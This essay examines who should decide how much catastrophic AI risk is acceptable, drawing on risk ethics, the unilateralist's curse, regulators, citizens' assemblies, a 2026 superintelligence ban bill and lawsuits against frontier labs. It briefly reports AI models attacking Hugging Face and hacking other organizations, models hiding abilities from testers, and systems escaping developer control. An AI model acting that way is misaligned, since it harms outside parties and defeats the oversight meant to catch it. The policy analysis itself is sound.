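In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues for judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick thinks using it is justifiable to each of them, even though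 about 1,000 will probably die.

A 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone gives each child the same risk of death as a vaccine that kills one child in a thousand, but the AI could leave no children at all. A test based only on each person's own prospects misses that difference.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI development is harder to defend on these terms, because a few companies create most of the danger and nobody has guaranteed everyone else a share of the gains.

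Asking each person for consent wouldn't work. Häggström cites Hansson's point that if everyone could veto a large project, hardly any would go ahead, while under any weaker rule some people would lose the right to opt out. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Even then, an American election would consult only about 4% of the people at risk.

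### The people who would die waiting

The strongest reply to Häggström is that banning a technology also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to the ban. A cancer patient whom superintelligence might save could say that lawmakers who ban it are sacrificing her to protect people healthy enough to wait.

One answer is that a patient has no right to a cure that endangers everyone else. Doctors couldn't treat her by putting an untested drug in the public water supply, even if it were her only chance. This answer is better than saying that killing people is worse than failing to save them, because a government that stops someone from selling a cure does more than fail to help.

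The length of the delay also matters. Even if superintelligence would end all death at once, 0.75% of people would die during a one-year delay, so using that year to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still save more of the people now alive. The patient has a much stronger case against a permanent ban, because the deaths would continue forever while the benefit of avoiding the risk stayed the same.

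*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international human rights law obliges states to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious danger before they have proof. A European court has read the principle as putting health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. This ranking is a stronger argument against a company that wants profits than against the patient, whose interest is also in her health. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower version applies to catastrophes and requires governments to choose the least costly method that works, which favours a temporary pause over a permanent ban if a pause would be enough.

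Neither building superintelligence nor forbidding it has everyone's consent, so consent alone can't be the basis for choosing between them. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and people who disagree with the decision need reason to accept that authority as fair.

### One mistaken developer is enough

Even if every developer cared only about humanity, letting each one decide alone would make a disastrous launch more likely. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish the details. Most think publishing is too risky, but the most optimistic scientist mentions the discovery at a conference and it soon becomes widely known, which in effect decides the matter for everyone.

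If five developers could each launch a system that is too dangerous, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there would be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one would launch it. With ten developers, the chance would be 65%. If a launch needed approval from three of the five, the chance of a launch would be less than 1%. A vote helps much less if the developers all rely on the same flawed test, because they will then tend to make the same mistake.

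Requiring unanimous agreement can also block a safe system. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. A majority vote protects against both blocking a safe system and releasing a dangerous one. Releasing a dangerous one is the more serious mistake, because developers can reconsider a system they held back but can't reverse an extinction.

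Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to defer to the group to some extent, even without a formal vote. If four of five equally competent developers think a system is dangerous, the fifth should doubt its own judgment that the system is safe. If each developer is independently right nine times in ten, and dangerous systems are as common as safe ones, each judgment of danger multiplies the odds of danger by nine. The one judgment of safety divides them by nine, so the odds that the system is dangerous are 729 to 1.

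This advice is hard to follow in a commercial race, because rivals may call a launch dangerous so that they can catch up, and a leader who suspects this will discount their warnings.

### What each decision-maker knows and wants

AI companies know the most about their own models, but they also gain the most from launching them. On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei proposed that leading companies agree on safety standards and speed limits, with a government waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The same article reports an objection from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, that a few companies with similar commercial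 interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Such rules might favour Cohere's larger rivals, so Gomez has an interest of his own, but he is right that a limit the leading companies choose together will probably suit them.

An independent board can include directors who own no shares, but they still depend on management for most of their information, and nobody outside the company elected them. Staff and investors can also force them to back down, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

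Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which gives them a good reason to resist wishful thinking. But an insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so its prices are a poor measure of the worst cases. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Courts face a similar limit, because they usually award damages after the harm and can't collect more than a company owns.

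Expert regulators can hire people who understand the technology and own no shares in it, but they are usually biased towards caution. If a drug regulator approves a medicine that kills 100 people, the victims' families will demand an inquiry. If it delays one that would have saved 1,000, most of the families will never know that the medicine could have helped. For the project that brings society a gain of 10 if it succeeds and a loss of 90 if it fails, a regulator who counted the loss five times would reject any chance of failure above about 2%, instead of 10%.

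The threat of blame might not have the same effect when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. An official could have more to fear from a president who accuses the agency of letting China win. Regulators also rely on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later.

Legislatures have a better claim than any of these to decide what their own citizens should risk, but governments have military and economic stakes in AI. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves and wants to keep the United States ahead of China. A fast-growing AI industry also brings investment and tax revenue. Politicians also respond to elections, and Berkowitz noted that, with the midterms 51 days away, many had begun to see the appeal of cracking down on AI. Voters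 can correct a government that is too close to industry, but most have little time to study AI, and children and foreigners can't vote.

A citizens' assembly gives a group of people, chosen largely at random, time to hear experts and debate a question. Ireland used one with 99 members to consider abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved a change to the constitution. Few randomly chosen people would own AI companies or owe them anything. But whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers could strongly influence the result. An assembly of 99 also gives only a rough estimate of what the whole country would think after the same discussion.

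Only an international body could represent most of the people at risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the race to build superintelligence as a collective action problem, in which each competitor has reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. Amodei ranked possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the coordination needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" at present.

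Countries also want different things from such a body. A country that is ahead has reason to seek a freeze, which a country that is behind has reason to refuse until it catches up. Amodei argues that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. If he is right, how cautious they can be depends on a military estimate that few of their citizens will see.

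In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for the ability to slow down. This is a smaller request than slowing down now, and people who disagree about the risk can support it.

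### Dividing the decision

Technical experts are best placed to estimate how large a risk is, because that depends on facts about AI systems. But how much risk is acceptable depends on what people value, and an engineer's opinion on that deserves no more weight than a nurse's. A specialist agency could therefore estimate the risk, while a legislature, perhaps advised by a citizens' assembly, sets the limit.

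Experts may be reluctant to let others decide how much risk is acceptable. When Schuett and colleagues asked which groups should help set risk thresholds, academic and research institutions came first of six and the general public came last. Participants also thought conflicts of interest were the most serious difficulty in setting and checking thresholds.

Experts' estimates need scrutiny too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would have catastrophic results within five years. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts put all 24 above 5% and five above 10%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70%. So the risks must overlap heavily, or the estimates are too high. According to the study, the estimates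 agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so a risk the experts put at 10% could be 1%.

With that much uncertainty, value judgments can influence the estimate. Suppose an agency thinks the risk from a new model is probably 1% but could be 5%, and the legal limit is 2%. The launch would be legal if the agency used the first number but not if it used the second. The legislature should therefore decide both what the limit is and how sure the agency must be that the risk is below it. It should also say who has the burden of proof. Häggström would require developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. That seems right, because they create the danger and hold most of the evidence.

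### Partial remedies

Smaller changes could reduce the influence of private stakes without waiting for a new system of government. Companies have already tried setting limits before they know a model's test results. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back these up. That criticism was harsh on OpenAI, which had already paused some training in August 2026. But Anthropic had loosened its own policy that February, and any company can rewrite a limit it wrote itself, so a limit is much more reliable if changing it requires an outsider's agreement.

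Limits based on safety tests also depend on how reliable the tests are, and a model may pass only because the tests missed something. Häggström points out that developers can't test every situation in which a model will be used, that a capable model might hide its abilities, and that testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This access is useful, but it doesn't give the evaluators a veto over launches. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that the arrangement will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they make firm public commitments.

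If reviewers with a real veto blocked 80% of the dangerous launches that developers wrongly thought safe, each developer's 10% chance of making such a launch would fall to 2%, and the chance that at least one of five did so would fall from 41% to just under 10%. The reviewers would need their own tests and funding, because if they relied on the company's reasoning, they would repeat its mistakes.

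A leader could also sell their shares or step aside from launch decisions. Selling removes part of the financial motive but leaves the desire for status, power and a longer life. It also removes the leader's fear that the share price will fall after an accident, so it could make some leaders less careful. Stepping aside works only if the person who takes over the decisions neither reports to the leader nor holds the same stake.

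Executives would still have something to lose if their company could take back their pay. British rules allow banks to recover senior bankers' bonuses, for seven years or more, in cases of misconduct or serious failures of risk management. An AI company could hold back part of its executives' pay for ten years and cancel it after a major accident. However, nobody could reclaim pay after human extinction, and executives might hide smaller accidents to protect their money. Compulsory insurance would make companies bear the cost of many ordinary accidents, and insurers could demand better safeguards, but they could not cover a disaster whose losses exceeded what the whole insurance industry could pay.

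The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using near misses to make companies pay for the disasters they risked. For example, a project might have a 1% chance of a modest accident and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. No court could collect $10 trillion after the catastrophe, but the risk of it adds $1 billion to the project's expected harm. To charge the company that $1 billion on average, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages whenever the modest accident happened. The company would then have a reason to avoid the catastrophe.

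Current law is far from this. American courts rarely let punitive damages exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm. A judge would also have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk in advance.

California is suing OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, which did far less harm than a catastrophe would. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with safeguards removed, in a flawed environment. The unfair competition law the state relies on caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, though one incident can involve many violations. The complaint also says that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A law that punished near misses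 heavily would need to reward prompt reporting, or companies would have even less reason to look for near misses.

Staff often know about a danger before any regulator does. Protecting staff who disagree with their employer imposes little burden, and it helps even if only a few of their warnings turn out to be right. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. A law could reduce this problem by naming the regulators and evaluators to whom employees may always disclose safety information, and by making the company prove that any later dismissal had another cause. Employees would still have to keep trade secrets from the press and rivals.

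### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would take the decision about acceptable risk away from companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", usually understood as forced closure, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

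Unlike voluntary restraint, a ban would let elected representatives set the limit, and a company that held back would no longer lose ground to American rivals. The bill would also remove the unilateralist's curse within the United States, since one optimistic developer could no longer lawfully go ahead alone. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games".

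The main objection to Sanders and Casar's bill is that it would ban too much. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which existing models arguably already do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw products in use today. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

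This objection is strong, but it concerns the drafting more than the aim. Congress could write narrower definitions, or let the new agency set and update technical limits. Without exceptions, the ban on possession could also stop safety researchers from studying the most dangerous systems.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The danger is growing. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. But Reason notes that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A narrower law would still have to distinguish an AI that helps a programmer find a bug from one that runs a research programme.

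Another weakness of a permanent ban is that it assumes no future evidence could make superintelligence worth the risk, which is difficult to justify to people who would die without it. Congress could instead pause development while the evidence is uncertain and end the pause when the evidence improves. A later Congress could also repeal a permanent ban, but the ban's supporters would have to explain why they hadn't included a way to lift it.

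Under the bill, Congress would set the basic limit, and a cabinet department with an expert advisory board would make the technical judgments. This division is sensible, but a president who wanted to win a race with China could weaken the rules, because the president can fire the cabinet secretary. A ban in one country would also leave foreign developers free to continue. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but it is unclear whether these would be enough.

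Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for regulation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying more capable AI systems. They also asked the court to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

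Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the nonprofits' claims, which no court has ruled on. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. They list five practices, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which in law means activity that interferes with a community's health, safety or property.

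The plaintiffs' best evidence is what the companies' own leaders have said about the danger, and incidents in which AI systems hacked into outside organizations. Courts often order people to stop a dangerous activity before it kills anyone, so the plaintiffs don't need to wait for a catastrophe. If the case proceeds, they could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That might reveal what risk the companies privately believe they are taking, which would be valuable even if the plaintiffs lost.

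The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. They say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, which may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. They must also show that developing a more capable model breaks the law, and a general warning that AI could destroy civilization doesn't prove that a particular model is unsafe.

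A judge is also poorly placed to decide how much catastrophic risk the world should accept. Two opposing parties select the evidence, nobody represents the patients who might benefit, and the judge's order would bind only five groups of companies. If those companies stopped and others didn't, a less careful developer might take the lead.

The suit could also make leaders less honest. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's public estimate of the danger, which is 25%. If a court treats an estimate like this as a reason to close the executive's company, other executives will learn not to give one. Laws that require companies to disclose serious risks to investors would limit this effect, but companies can satisfy them with vaguer language than Amodei has used.

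AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies publicly agreed to slow down, or "pace the frontier", and so illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Endorsing the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of a binding deal. Still, the risk of such suits gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to avoid detailed agreements on safety. Congress could remove that risk by allowing competitors to cooperate on safety limits approved by a public agency, which would also answer part of Gomez's objection.

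Florida made a more modest request in September, in a separate case against OpenAI. It asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge hasn't yet ruled. An order like that would suit a court better than a complete freeze, because the judge wouldn't have to decide how much risk humanity should accept. But someone would still have to choose the overseers and tell them what limit to enforce.
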